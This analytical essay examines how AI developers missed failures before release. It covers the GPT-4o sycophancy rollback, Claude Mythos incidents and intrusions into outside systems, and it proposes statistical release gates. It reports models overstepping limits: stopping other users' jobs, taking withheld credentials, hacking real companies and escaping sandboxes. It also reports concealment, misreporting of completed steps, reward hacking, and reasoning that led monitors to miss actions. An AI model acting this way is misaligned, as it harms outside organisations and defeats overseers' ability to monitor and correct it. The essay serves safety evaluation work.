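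OpenAI builds such updates from many small changes to training, which it tests separately and then combines into one model. The last stage is reinforcement learning on several reward signals at once, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The weight on each signal affects how the finished model behaves.

The April update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and brought in fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

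OpenAI has not published the weights, but invented numbers show how harmless changes can add up. Suppose the main signal scores a flattering answer 0.3 below a frank one, while the thumbs signal scores it 0.5 above. If thumbs have a share $w$ of the total weight, the flattering answer's advantage is

$$-0.3(1-w) + 0.5w = 0.8w - 0.3$$

Moving 20% of the weight to thumbs ratings leaves the flattering answer 0.14 behind the frank one, so training still discourages flattery. Moving another 20% puts the flattering answer 0.02 ahead, so training encourages flattery. A team that tested either change alone would have seen the frank answer score higher.

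### Why the review let it through

Before launch, OpenAI ran offline evaluations (fixed test sets for skills such as mathematics, coding and chat) and safety evaluations, and had experienced staff try the model. It also ran an A/B test, which gave the new version to a small share of users and compared their reactions with everyone else's.

The offline results generally looked good, but none of the tests that informed the launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI's published rules for its models discourage sycophancy, and staff had been discussing the risk for some time. The company was also researching emotional reliance, but had not made that work part of the launch process. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users.

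The A/B test had a different weakness. It was a poor independent check because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, which the update had just added to the training reward. A held-out judge should share as little as possible with the reward it is checking for the same reason. If users gave flattery a thumbs-up, a larger A/B test would only have made the case for launching look stronger.

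Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between their unease and the positive numbers, and launched the model because trial users seemed to like it. It later called the decision "the wrong call".

The decision is easier to criticise in hindsight. OpenAI does not report how often its testers had been uneasy about updates that turned out well, so outsiders cannot tell how reliable a warning this was. But even an imperfect warning can justify a delay, and the testers' comments could have prompted someone to read a few hundred conversations and ask what had changed about the tone.

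By Sunday 27 April, early use had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the flattery, and on Monday began returning users to the previous version, a rollback that took about a day. It then promised to add sycophancy tests to the launch process and to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B results look good.

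### Was it over-optimisation?

Under Wahi's definition, over-optimisation requires average proxy reward to rise while average true quality falls. OpenAI published neither curve, but proxy reward probably rose and true quality probably fell, since trial users seemed to like the new version and OpenAI judged it bad enough to withdraw. OpenAI also blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Users click thumbs-up moments after reading an answer, before they find out whether acting on it was a mistake.

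The gold-model experiments keep the reward fixed and optimise the policy further until quality peaks and then falls. In this case, OpenAI changed the reward between versions, and its account does not mention a checkpoint at which quality was highest. The update arguably over-optimised for immediate approval, but the evidence suggests that the mix of rewards contributed more than the amount of training, so stopping earlier might have reduced the flattery without removing it.

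This was not a rare failure either. If a model flatters people in just 1 of every 20 conversations, a sample of 100 conversations has a 99.4% chance of including at least one example. OpenAI's tests almost certainly contained many flattering answers, but the scoring did not count them as a fault.

Serious harm may have been much rarer than flattery. OpenAI mentions risks to mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour, but gives no figures. Even if one user in a million had come to serious harm, that would have been 500 people a week. Testers could have seen the risk by measuring ordinary flattery, without having to find a case of serious harm.

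### Claude Mythos Preview's good average

Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview for a much wider range of misbehaviour and described it as "exceptionally well aligned in its average-case behavior". But Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model also concludes that it probably posed a greater alignment-related risk than any model the company had released before.

Anthropic explains this by comparing the model to an experienced mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but leads clients up more dangerous climbs. Suppose a new model is half as likely as the old one to act recklessly in a session, but staff run three times as many sessions with it and each reckless act does twice the damage. Total harm then triples, even though the model behaves better.

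During internal use, Anthropic observed a few dozen significant incidents. Nearly all, including all the most severe, involved earlier versions of the model. In one, a researcher asked the model to stop a particular evaluation job, and it stopped every similar job, including other users' jobs, despite specific warnings to be careful. In another, it posted internal technical material on a public website against the user's intent. Some versions obtained credentials that Anthropic had deliberately withheld. In a few cases the model appeared to recognise that an action was forbidden and then tried to conceal it.

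Anthropic is fairly confident that the model was trying to finish its assigned tasks by unacceptable means and had no hidden goal. It says the final version still takes reckless shortcuts when the stakes are lower, although it has not seen that version repeat the severe misbehaviour.

### What the audit could measure

Anthropic's main behavioural test was an automated audit based on about 1,150 scenario descriptions, most of them written by staff. For each one, an investigator model set up the situation and probed the tested model's behaviour, sometimes over dozens of separate conversations. A judge model then scored the session on several dozen qualities, such as deception and reckless use of tools. Two investigator models each worked through the full list, producing about 2,300 sessions per tested model.

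Each quality's published score is an average over those sessions, with a maximum of 10. A single session in which the model did something disastrous could add less than 0.005 to the average. The averages are better for showing whether one model behaves worse than another across many scenarios, which is mainly how Anthropic uses them.

Two further tests checked for destructive actions. In one, the model had to finish a difficult task under time pressure, with no human available and a harmful shortcut it could take. Another language model simulated the tools, so the model's actions could do no real damage. The final version acted destructively 0.3% of the time and failed to make a reasonable attempt another 0.5% of the time, the best results of any Claude model in the comparison.

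The other test started from real coding sessions in which a Claude model had done something destructive. Anthropic cut each record just before that action and had the models continue from there. Mythos Preview took a destructive action less often than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, whichever model had produced the original session. How much less often depended heavily on which model that was, because a model tends to look worse when it starts from its own past mistakes.

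Anthropic also monitored internal use of the model. An automated system reviewed completed work, and Anthropic reported these limits on how often the system found certain behaviours in any version of the model.

| Behaviour | Reported rate |
|---|---|
| Trying to get around a restriction to finish a task | Below 0.01% of completions |
| Starting other agents with looser permissions than the user probably intended | Below 0.01% of completions |
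| Clear dishonesty | Below 0.0002% of completions |
| Sharing confidential material through outside services | Below 0.0002% of completions |
| Clear cover-ups | Below one in a million coding-agent transcripts |

These rates look tiny partly because they are measured per completion. A completion is a single output from the model, and a long agent session can contain hundreds. At 0.01% per completion, a session of 200 completions would have about a 2% chance of including an attempt to get around a restriction, if the attempts were independent. The rates also leave out any attempts the monitor missed.

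But some of the behaviours were far too rare for the audit to find by chance. It could find them only by creating situations that made them much more likely, and Anthropic says it struggled to imitate the long sessions on networked computers where the incidents had happened.

### The 24-hour check

Anthropic had been worried enough about the model's abilities to add a new safeguard before staff could use it widely. For 24 hours, it kept the first usable version out of its internal agent tools and let only a small group of testers use it. They ran about a dozen assessments in parallel, including a larger automated audit and a version of it that suppressed the model's awareness of being tested. They also replayed a week of real requests to internal coding agents, and security specialists tried to get the model to steal its own weights.

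The testers found no sign of a coherent harmful goal, and Anthropic released the model internally on 24 February 2026. They did find some relevant faults. For example, the model sometimes claimed to have completed steps it had not, and it was better than its predecessor at carrying out a hidden side task without a monitor noticing. The most worrying behaviour appeared only later, during monitored internal use.

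Anthropic's retrospective gives several reasons. The automated investigator could not convincingly fake very long sessions, and many of the worst behaviours were so rare that finding them required many transcripts. The small test group produced less varied work than the whole company would have, but admitting more people would have defeated the purpose of holding the model back. A one-day deadline also encouraged testers to concentrate on the most blatant failures.

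More time would probably have helped with rarity and the choice of targets, but less with the realism of the long sessions. Anthropic still considers the check worthwhile and plans to repeat it, with rehearsals on earlier versions and more tests inside its real agent software.

### Did the averages mislead, or did the process work?

In defence of the process, Anthropic found the problem before the public had access. Monitoring detected incidents in internal use, Anthropic adjusted the training several times in response, and the final version behaved much better. Anthropic gave it only to a limited set of partner organisations and warned them not to use it where a reckless action could do hard-to-reverse damage.

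Monitoring had also caught a problem during training. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Mythos Preview in February. The model had begun to address notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It had also learned to add excessive disclaimers to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic returned to a checkpoint from before these behaviours appeared and changed the training tasks.

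However, Anthropic restricted access to the model largely because it could find and exploit security flaws, not in response to the incidents. It might have released an equally reckless model to the general public if that model had been worse at hacking. Some external pilot users had already received earlier versions, and Anthropic's own staff had been exposed to them. Anthropic admits that it did not know how risky those versions were when it first used them.

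The averages were accurate for what they measured. Every version that Anthropic used seemed less inclined to take unwanted actions than Opus 4.6, and the company still believes this was true. The averages were misleading only as a guide to total risk, because they held the situation constant while staff were giving the model longer tasks, more access and less supervision. Internal monitoring made up for that, though some real incidents still occurred. Relying on monitoring is reasonable when the damage is a batch of lost evaluation jobs, but it cannot undo the posting of confidential material on a public website.

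### Mythos 5 and a choice between two versions

In June 2026, Anthropic released its next model to selected partners as Claude Mythos 5 and to everyone else, with extra safeguards, as Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes an expanded audit, with about 1,450 scenarios and 2,900 sessions per model. On broad measures, Mythos 5 was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.8, slightly behind Mythos Preview and ahead of the other earlier Claude models.

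The results were less reassuring in a narrower test, where Anthropic again restarted coding sessions from just before a destructive action. Mythos 5 acted destructively more often than Opus 4.8. Its actions also tended to affect more people, for instance by altering a shared database instead of a local file, and they bypassed safeguards more often. Anthropic called this an apparent regression, but noted that it flagged destructive behaviour in only 1–2% of sessions.

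AISI found a larger difference in a test of sabotage. It gave each model a record in which the model already seemed to be undermining safety research, and checked whether the model would continue. Mythos 5 actively continued the sabotage 14% of the time, compared with 2% for Mythos Preview and 1% for Opus 4.8. AISI cautioned that a model might never encounter such a situation in real use, but called the increase noteworthy. Mythos 5 did not begin any sabotage unprompted.

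Three months later, Anthropic revealed that it had trained two versions of Mythos 5. It trained one partly on tasks that the model could not legitimately complete, and on those tasks rewarded it only for accepting failure without trying to get around the obstacle. Anthropic left these tasks out of the other version's training because it had weak evidence that they made the model lazy. It also penalised that version for asking the user unnecessary questions.

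The version without the special tasks did slightly worse on the alignment tests. The difference was within the variation Anthropic had seen between training runs, and the version still scored about as well as Mythos Preview. Employees found it much more usable, so Anthropic released it. The company no longer thinks the tasks were a major cause of laziness, and is now reasonably confident that removing them was a mistake.

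The decision resembles OpenAI's in 2025, when the company gave more weight to people's liking for a model than to a weak sign of a problem. Anthropic had roughly the right kind of measurement, but it was too imprecise to settle the question. A real regression can produce a difference within normal variation, so such a difference is not evidence that two models are equally safe. Anthropic also had a specific reason to expect a regression, because it had removed training intended to prevent the behaviour.

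### Four intrusions into real systems

The consequences of this kind of behaviour became clearer on 21 July, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then searched its own records of 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of outside organisations (Anthropic, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026).

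The search had missed some relevant transcripts, and in August Anthropic found a fourth incident, dating from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts from testing, training and other work. An automated scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. According to Anthropic's September assessment, the wider search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. That is reassuring but not conclusive, because a search that finds four out of four known cases could still have a true catch rate as low as 47%, at 95% confidence.

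All four incidents happened in exercises from the same outside company, in which the model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden text. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but it did because someone had misconfigured the environment. The instructions also didn't specify which systems the model could attack. The models were running without the usual safeguards against hacking, which is standard when developers want to measure what a model can do.

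| Model | What happened | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Entered an outside organisation's systems after its own target became unreachable | Treated them as part of the exercise; had tried to abandon the task |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | In four runs, attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one | Recognised that the company was real but assumed it had permission |
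| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 real systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Kept concluding that everything was simulated |
| Internal research model | Broke into one organisation's application | Eventually realised it was real and stopped |

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a model failure, because the models arguably had good reason to believe they were in a simulation. It withdrew that explanation in September, after rerunning parts of the sessions with altered evidence. In the reruns, Mythos 5 continued even when the researchers made it clearer that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue. It also acknowledged that it had relied too much on what the models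 said they believed.

Opus 4.7 responded to a different kind of evidence. It took some action against the real company in about 69% of reruns from the original session. Adding proof that the company was long established barely changed that rate, but a notice on the company's system forbidding access reduced it to about 23%, and a firm instruction from the user reduced it to zero. A clearer prompt might have prevented that incident. The research model seems to have stopped partly by luck, since it did so in only about 5% of reruns from the same point.

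So the misconfiguration was necessary for the intrusions but does not fully explain them. A sealed environment would have prevented the harm to outside organisations, but the models would still have had the same attitude to obstacles, and Anthropic would have had less reason to look for it.

### Rebuilding the missing situation

None of Anthropic's pre-release tests had indicated anything this severe. The company had never tested an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no legitimate solution. After the incidents, it built several such tests in simulation. In one, the model could retrieve the hidden text only by going outside the permitted targets. In another, the model was given ordinary software tasks that it could not complete without testing the limits of its isolated environment. The table shows the share of runs in which each model took a severely harmful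 action in the first test and the share in which it tried to break out in the second.

| Model | Severe harm in the hacking exercise | Attempted breakout in software tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

In June, Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 had looked roughly equal on the broad audit, but they were 43 percentage points apart in the hacking exercise. The order was different on the software tasks, where Sonnet 4.6 did worst, although Anthropic's text describes Mythos 5 as the most likely to attempt a breakout.

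The 82% does not estimate how Mythos 5 behaves in ordinary use, because the investigator model was trying to provoke misconduct and few users would create an impossible hacking task with unclear boundaries. In every run with severe harm, the tested model had correctly concluded that the situation was fake in some way. Even so, the result suggests that the behaviour may have been common in the situation that led to the original incidents. Those incidents occurred in six of 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500, but most runs did not give the model the same opportunity.

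A developer who looked only at average scores could again have missed the difference, even in a test that Anthropic designed after the incidents. The test scored models from 1 to 10 on biased reasoning, with lower scores being better, in 12 situations chosen to provoke it. Mythos 5 averaged about 4, slightly better than Opus 4.8, although its scores varied widely. This result does not contradict the other test, which measured the models' actions rather than their reasoning.

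A training experiment links these failures to over-optimisation. Anthropic deliberately trained a Claude model on 80 real training tasks whose rewards it could earn by cheating. According to the Anthropic assessment, this model carried out the attack in 38% of runs of a simplified simulation of the attack on Hugging Face, while none of the eight released models in the comparison did so. Teaching a model to exploit flawed rewards can therefore make it more likely to cause serious harm elsewhere. However, the experiment used a concentrated set of flawed tasks, and Anthropic did not find a definite cause for Mythos 5's behaviour.

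### The newer models, and the limits of monitoring

Mythos 5.1 did much better than Mythos 5 on these tests. It also more readily admitted the flaws in the earlier models' reasoning when Anthropic showed it the transcripts. Anthropic attributes some of the improvement to a wider range of training tasks that reward a model for stopping. In a direct comparison from the same midpoint in training, adding more of these tasks gave an average biased-reasoning score of about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5.

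It is harder to tell whether later improvements will carry over to real use. As cheema's figures showed, awareness of testing influenced Mythos 5.2's choices in more audit transcripts than it influenced Mythos 5.1's. A better score from Mythos 5.2 in a simulated exercise could reflect better judgement, a better ability to recognise the exercise, or both.

Anthropic had been relying on monitoring to catch what its tests missed, but the four incidents showed that the monitoring had gaps too. The company had concentrated on internal use of its agents and acknowledges that it paid too little attention to evaluations run by outside partners. It found none of the intrusions until another company's disclosure prompted it to search, and it did not find the earliest, from January, until August. The first two affected organisations Anthropic reached had not noticed the intrusions either.

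Better coverage alone would not have been enough. When Anthropic later ran its offline monitor on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. The monitor was a language model, and Mythos 5's written reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. With that reasoning removed, it flagged about half. New monitors that can block an action before it happens caught the behaviour reliably, though Anthropic built them with these incidents in mind.

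This weakens the favourable reading of the Mythos Preview release. Monitoring found a few dozen incidents in internal use, but a similar monitor would have missed the most serious intrusion, for reasons unrelated to rarity.

### Three reasons a test can miss a failure

The number of failures that a test should record is roughly

$$n \times s \times f \times g$$

where $n$ is the number of sessions, $s$ the share that reproduce the dangerous situation, $f$ the chance that the model fails in that situation, and $g$ the chance that the grader counts it as a failure. A count of zero can result from a small value of any of them, and the remedies differ.

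The GPT-4o update had a problem with $g$. The model often flattered people in ordinary conversations, but no measurement treated flattery as a fault. Running ten times as many tests would have produced more flattering answers but still no recorded failures. OpenAI could have found the problem by scoring flattery in conversations it already had.

A failure can also be too rare for the size of the test, so that $n \times f$ is small. The cover-ups by early versions of Mythos Preview are the clearest example. Monitoring found clear cases in fewer than one in a million coding-agent transcripts. At that rate, 2,300 ordinary sessions would contain about 0.002 cases on average. More sessions do help here, but the number needed soon becomes impractical, and heavily monitored use may be the only source of enough data.

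For the four intrusions, $s$ was zero because no test before release had combined an impossible task, an open internet connection and instructions stating that there was no connection. Running a million more of the old tests would not have revealed how Mythos 5 would behave in that situation. Once Anthropic reproduced it, 150 runs were more than enough to reveal the behaviour.

A developer often cannot tell at first whether a test missed a failure because the failure was rare or because the test never included the situation that triggers it. Both probably contributed to most of Mythos Preview's incidents, since Anthropic's retrospective cites the number of transcripts as well as the difficulty of simulating long sessions. The developer can separate the two by recreating the circumstances of a known incident and running them repeatedly. If the failure returns in most runs, the original test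 lacked the right situation, and if it returns once in thousands of runs, the test was too small.

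## Setting the rule for release

OpenAI, with its April 2025 update, and Anthropic, with Mythos 5, both decided how to weigh the evidence after seeing it, when a popular model was ready to release. A developer can guard against this by writing down release gates beforehand, which are results that will stop a release whatever the average score.

### From a list of failures to a list of tests

To find the severe failures, the developer can consider the worst that each of the agent's tools could do and whether anyone could undo it. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) sorts deployments into four tiers, from irreversible harm in fields such as healthcare down to errors that a user can easily check. These tiers are too coarse for a list of gates. Code deployment falls in the tier for recoverable harm, yet an agent that deletes the only copy of a database while deploying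 code causes irreversible harm. The paper's criteria for rating individual failures are more useful: how far the harm reaches, whether anyone can reverse it, how independently the agent was acting, and whether someone would notice in time.

Each kind of failure then needs a tolerable rate, which is the number of failures the developer will accept in a period divided by the number of sessions it expects. Suppose the software that people use now destroys data in 1 of every 10,000 sessions, and the developer decides that an agent must do no worse. Agents A and B would handle a million sessions a day, so this rate allows up to 100 data losses a day, which may look shocking in writing but would be no lower if the developer left it unwritten.

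The next step is to choose evidence that can bound each rate. The table gives invented limits for three failures.

| Severe failure | Highest tolerable rate | Evidence | Result that blocks release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destroys a user's data permanently | 1 in 10,000 sessions | 77,500 ordinary sessions, with a program comparing storage before and after | Four or more losses |
| Carries on after the user says stop | 1 in 100,000 sessions | 600 sessions in which the user says stop | Any failure |
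| Sends a confidential file to an outsider | 1 in 1,000,000 sessions | 30,000 ordinary sessions and 300 trials of an approval step | Any wrongful attempt or wrongful approval |

With three data losses in 77,500 sessions, the 95% upper limit on the loss rate is 1 in 10,000. If the test allows no more than three losses, agent A would pass 93% of the time and agent B almost never.

An agent can ignore an instruction to stop only if someone gives one, so sessions without the instruction provide no evidence for that gate. If a share $s$ of real sessions contains the instruction, and the tolerable failure rate over all sessions is $r$, the agent may fail in up to $r/s$ of the sessions that contain it. Establishing that limit takes about $3s/r$ such sessions without a failure. If users say stop in 1 of every 500 sessions, 600 sessions with the instruction support the same limit as 300,000 ordinary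 ones. However, the developer has to estimate $s$ from existing records. If users actually say stop five times as often as estimated, 600 sessions without a failure support a limit of only 1 in 20,000 over all sessions, rather than 1 in 100,000.

Any one of the results in the last column is enough to block release. Average scores are used last, to choose among the candidates that passed every gate.

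### Whether a benchmark can support the decision

Many developers would rather use an existing benchmark as evidence than run thousands of their own sessions. In *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025) offer BenchRisk, a method for judging whether a benchmark is reliable enough for this purpose. They reviewed the documentation of 26 benchmarks and listed 57 ways a benchmark could mislead someone making a decision, along with 196 remedies.

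They group the problems under five headings, each of which suggests a practical question for a release gate on data loss. Does the test include situations in which agents lose data (comprehensiveness), and does the grader detect the loss (correctness)? Would a second run give the same result (consistency)? Can the person deciding on release tell what the result covers (intelligibility)? Will the test still be informative after developers have had a year to practise on it (longevity)?

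BenchRisk gives each problem a severity between 0 and 1 and a starting likelihood of 1. Remedies reduce one or both, and the benchmark gets points for the reduction. For example, letting developers run a benchmark as often as they like has a severity of 0.8. AILuminate, a safety benchmark, restricts this, which cuts the likelihood from 1 to 0.3. The risk falls from 0.8 to 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, so AILuminate gets 0.56 points. WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, has no such restriction and gets no points for this problem.

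All 26 benchmarks had significant risks under at least one heading. The severity ratings are expert estimates, and judging whether a benchmark has adopted a remedy is partly subjective. When five of the researchers scored the same benchmark separately, they all agreed on 117 of the 196 remedies. The score is also a sum of points, so fixing several minor problems can raise it as much as fixing a serious one. BenchRisk therefore works better as a checklist than as a score. For example, a benchmark that never checks whether the user's data survived cannot support a release rule on data loss, even if its total score is high.

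### Three rules applied to agents A and B

Suppose the developer somehow knows both agents' true failure rates. If its rule is to release the agent with the highest average score, it releases B, which scores 8.9 against A's 8.6.

A rule of lowest expected loss also counts the harm from failures. On the earlier figures, B's extra data losses outweigh its 0.3-point lead if each loss does more than about 1,700 points of harm. If one point in one session is worth 10 cents to a user, 1,700 points are worth $170. Few businesses would give up the only copy of their customer records for $170, so this rule probably favours A.

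Under the last rule, the developer sets a fixed limit on data loss and chooses among the agents below it by average score. Which agent is chosen depends on where the developer sets the limit.

| Rule | Decision if the true rates are known | Decision after 2,000 sessions each with no data loss |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average | B | B |
| Lowest expected loss, at $100 per data loss | B | B |
| Lowest expected loss, at $1,000 per data loss | A | B |
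| Limit of 1 in 2,000, then highest average | B | Neither yet |
| Limit of 1 in 10,000, then highest average | A | Neither yet |
| Limit of 1 in 100,000, then highest average | Neither | Neither yet |

A loose limit can be worse than none, because it makes a bad choice look careful. With a limit of 1 in 2,000, both agents pass and the developer picks B for its higher average score. If a data loss costs $1,000, B's 180 extra losses a day cost $180,000, six times what users gain from its better score. Even a limit of 1 in 10,000 allows an agent whose data losses do harm equal to a full point per session, more than three times B's lead in average score. When several candidates pass, the developer should compare their failure counts before choosing between them on a small difference in average score.

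### When the test is too small to decide

The right-hand column of the table is closer to what developers face. There is a 64% chance that neither agent destroys any data in 2,000 sessions, in which case B scores higher even under the expected-loss rule. Replacing the observed rate of zero with its upper limit of 0.15% does not change the order, because it lowers both scores equally. At $1,000 per loss, both scores drop by 15 points and fall below zero, which is a reason to release neither agent. A developer who only compares the two agents with each other would miss this.

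A gate therefore needs a third outcome, "inconclusive", besides pass and block. With a limit of 1 in 10,000, no agent can pass a test of 2,000 sessions, because even a run with no data losses only bounds the rate at 1 in 667. Two data losses would be enough to block, since an agent exactly at the limit would have two or more in less than 2% of such tests. Zero or one would be inconclusive, and B would get that result 94% of the time.

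The developer can work all of this out before running any sessions. It should also decide in advance not to release fully if the gate is undecided. Otherwise, a team that wanted to release B would have an incentive to keep the test small.

### What can replace the missing evidence

If a larger test is impractical, the developer can make failures less harmful. For example, instead of deleting files, the agent could move them to a store that keeps them for 30 days. Users could then recover a file the agent removed by mistake, as long as they notice within that time.

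Restricting the agent's permissions can also replace a failure rate that is too low to test with two that are high enough to test. Confirming with 95% confidence that the agent leaks fewer than one file per million sessions would take three million sessions without a leak. If the agent has to ask the user before sending anything to a new address, a leak requires both a wrong attempt and the user's approval. If the agent wrongly tries to send a file in fewer than 1 in 10,000 sessions, and users approve fewer than 1 in 100 of those requests, then fewer than one file leaks per million sessions. The developer can confirm the first rate with 30,000 sessions without a wrong attempt, and the second with 300 trials in which users refuse every wrong request. Together, two 95% limits guarantee only 90% confidence. The calculation also assumes that users are as careful in real use as in the trials,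 which may be false if the agent gives them a persuasive reason to approve the wrong recipient.

A safeguard counts as evidence for release only while it is running. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, some of Anthropic's traffic ran without bioweapon filters from May 2025 until April 2026. A release rule that relies on a safeguard should include a regular check that the safeguard is on.

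The developer can collect the remaining sessions from actual use through a staged release. If deletions are reversible, it could give the agent to a random 1% of users, which would produce about 10,000 sessions a day. After eight days it would have the 77,500 sessions that the data-loss gate requires, and these would represent real use much better than invented sessions.

The developer also needs to set the number of failures at which it will withdraw the agent. The gate allows three data losses, so the fourth would trigger withdrawal. Agent B would reach four in about two days, and its users could get their files back. The developer would wrongly withdraw agent A 7% of the time. If the developer skipped this stage and released B to everyone with ordinary deletion, a threshold of 50 losses in a day would catch it within about six hours, but 50 users would have permanently lost their data.

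*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a real release of this kind. OpenAI gave some staff monitored access to a model built to work alone for long periods. The model misbehaved in ways that existing tests had missed, such as getting around restrictions to publish its results on a public site. OpenAI paused access, turned the incidents into new tests, and trained the model to remember its instructions for longer. It also added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session, because steps that look acceptable one by one can add up to something the user would not have approved.

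OpenAI then replayed a small set of the situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged those they missed to be low in severity. It restored limited access and, several weeks later, had seen no serious circumvention.

The account supports starting with few users, since the pause came before wider access. But OpenAI gives no counts of sessions or failures, so outsiders can't use "several weeks" to calculate an upper limit on the failure rate. In one case that OpenAI graded as low-severity, the model issued a command that would have killed every process it had permission to kill on the machine it was using, but the command timed out. The damage might have been minor even if the command had run. Still, the release rule should classify attempts by what they would have done, because a similar command may not time out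 in future.

### Objections to gates

A long list of release gates can block most sound models. If each gate has an independent 5% chance of wrongly blocking a sound model, the model passes all 50 gates with probability $0.95^{50}$, about 8%. With five gates, it passes about 77% of the time. Real gates often share test sessions or judges, so some of their errors coincide. This makes wrongful blocks less likely than the calculation suggests, but a long list can still block too many sound models.

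The easiest way to reduce false blocks is to use gates only for severe failures. Larger tests also help, but they require many sessions. To keep the total chance of a false block at 5% across 50 gates, each gate could wrongly block only about 0.1% of the time. For agent A, that would mean running about 170,000 sessions on the data-loss gate and allowing ten losses. An option that needs fewer sessions is to repeat a failed test on fresh sessions and block only after a second failure. With a 5% false-block rate per test, fifty gates would then block a sound model 12% of the time, but an agent exactly at the limit would pass about 10% of the time instead of 5%.

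Even a rough guess at the cost of a data loss is enough to choose between A and B, because someone who puts it at $500 and someone who puts it at $50,000 will both choose A. The guess would matter if plausible estimates fell on both sides of $170. Choosing a fixed limit of 1 in 10,000 over 1 in 100,000 also requires a judgement of how bad a data loss is, even if no one puts a price on it.

A more serious worry is that developers will optimise against the release test and turn it into another proxy reward. They can do this without training on the test, by repeatedly submitting new versions. If they submit 20 versions of an unsafe agent and each has a 5% chance of passing, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of Oxford University warns that training a model to do better on the tests where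 a problem appeared may leave the cause in place.

OpenAI had a more encouraging result with the long-running model. The company found that improving the model's performance on tests built from real incidents also made it safer in use, though it published no figures. Perhaps the result depends on how closely the training copies the test. Developers can limit the damage by keeping the gate's scenarios out of training, recording every attempt to pass, and using fresh scenarios for the final decision. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview has a section on the risks of "contamination or 'Goodharting'".

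Delaying a full release also costs money. Suppose agent A is already in use and the developer is considering B without knowing how often it loses data. At 10 cents a point, B's better score is worth $30,000 a day, so eight days of limited release give up about $240,000. If B went straight to everyone and nobody noticed its data losses for 30 days, the extra losses would cost $5.4 million at $1,000 each, while the better score would be worth $0.9 million. On these figures, the delay is worthwhile if there is more than about a 5% chance that B loses data this often.

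But if a monitor led the developer to withdraw B after six hours, the net cost would be less than $40,000, and the delay would pay only if the developer were already 86% sure that B was dangerous. So the objection is a good one for failures that people notice at once and can fix with money. Waiting makes more sense when the harm stays hidden or cannot be repaired with money.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic did in late 2026

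In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled a model that would probably have won under the highest-average rule. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, reports that the company had expected GPT-6.1 Astra to be a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially at tasks without human help. According to Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, it did worse than GPT-6 Astra on two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within what the user had authorised and whether it accurately reported what it had done. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that OpenAI confirmed the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

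Andrea Baronchelli, a professor of complexity science who commented for the Science Media Centre, compared the decision to a carmaker holding back a car whose brakes sometimes fail. All brakes sometimes fail, but carmakers still sell cars because failures are rare enough. Baronchelli also said that the information released did not show how likely this model was to cause harm. It is also unclear whether the rule for release set a fixed limit or compared the model with the previous one. A comparison alone would let a new model fail as often as the old one did, even if that was too often.

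OpenAI set out its wider process in November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes three stages: research in isolation, use by staff, and release to the public. Before each move to the next stage, the model and its safeguards have to pass a safety review, and OpenAI will withhold the model if the evidence falls short. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it does not yet trust a model's training to prevent harm. Staff use exposes internal messages and source code to the model, so OpenAI first replays records of earlier coding work to see how the model behaves. Before public release, OpenAI adds tests, with outside testers for the most capable models, and reviews the alerts from staff use.

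This is close to the staged release described above, but the firm numbers are about speed. OpenAI can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* describes another fixed rule, under which OpenAI halts a flagged process unless staff can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert was false. This rule is useful because the process is stopped if staff are still unsure. On 20 September, monitoring detected a research agent's unauthorised internet access within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the work continued for another two and a half hours. At full volume, agent B would destroy the data of about 21 users in that time.

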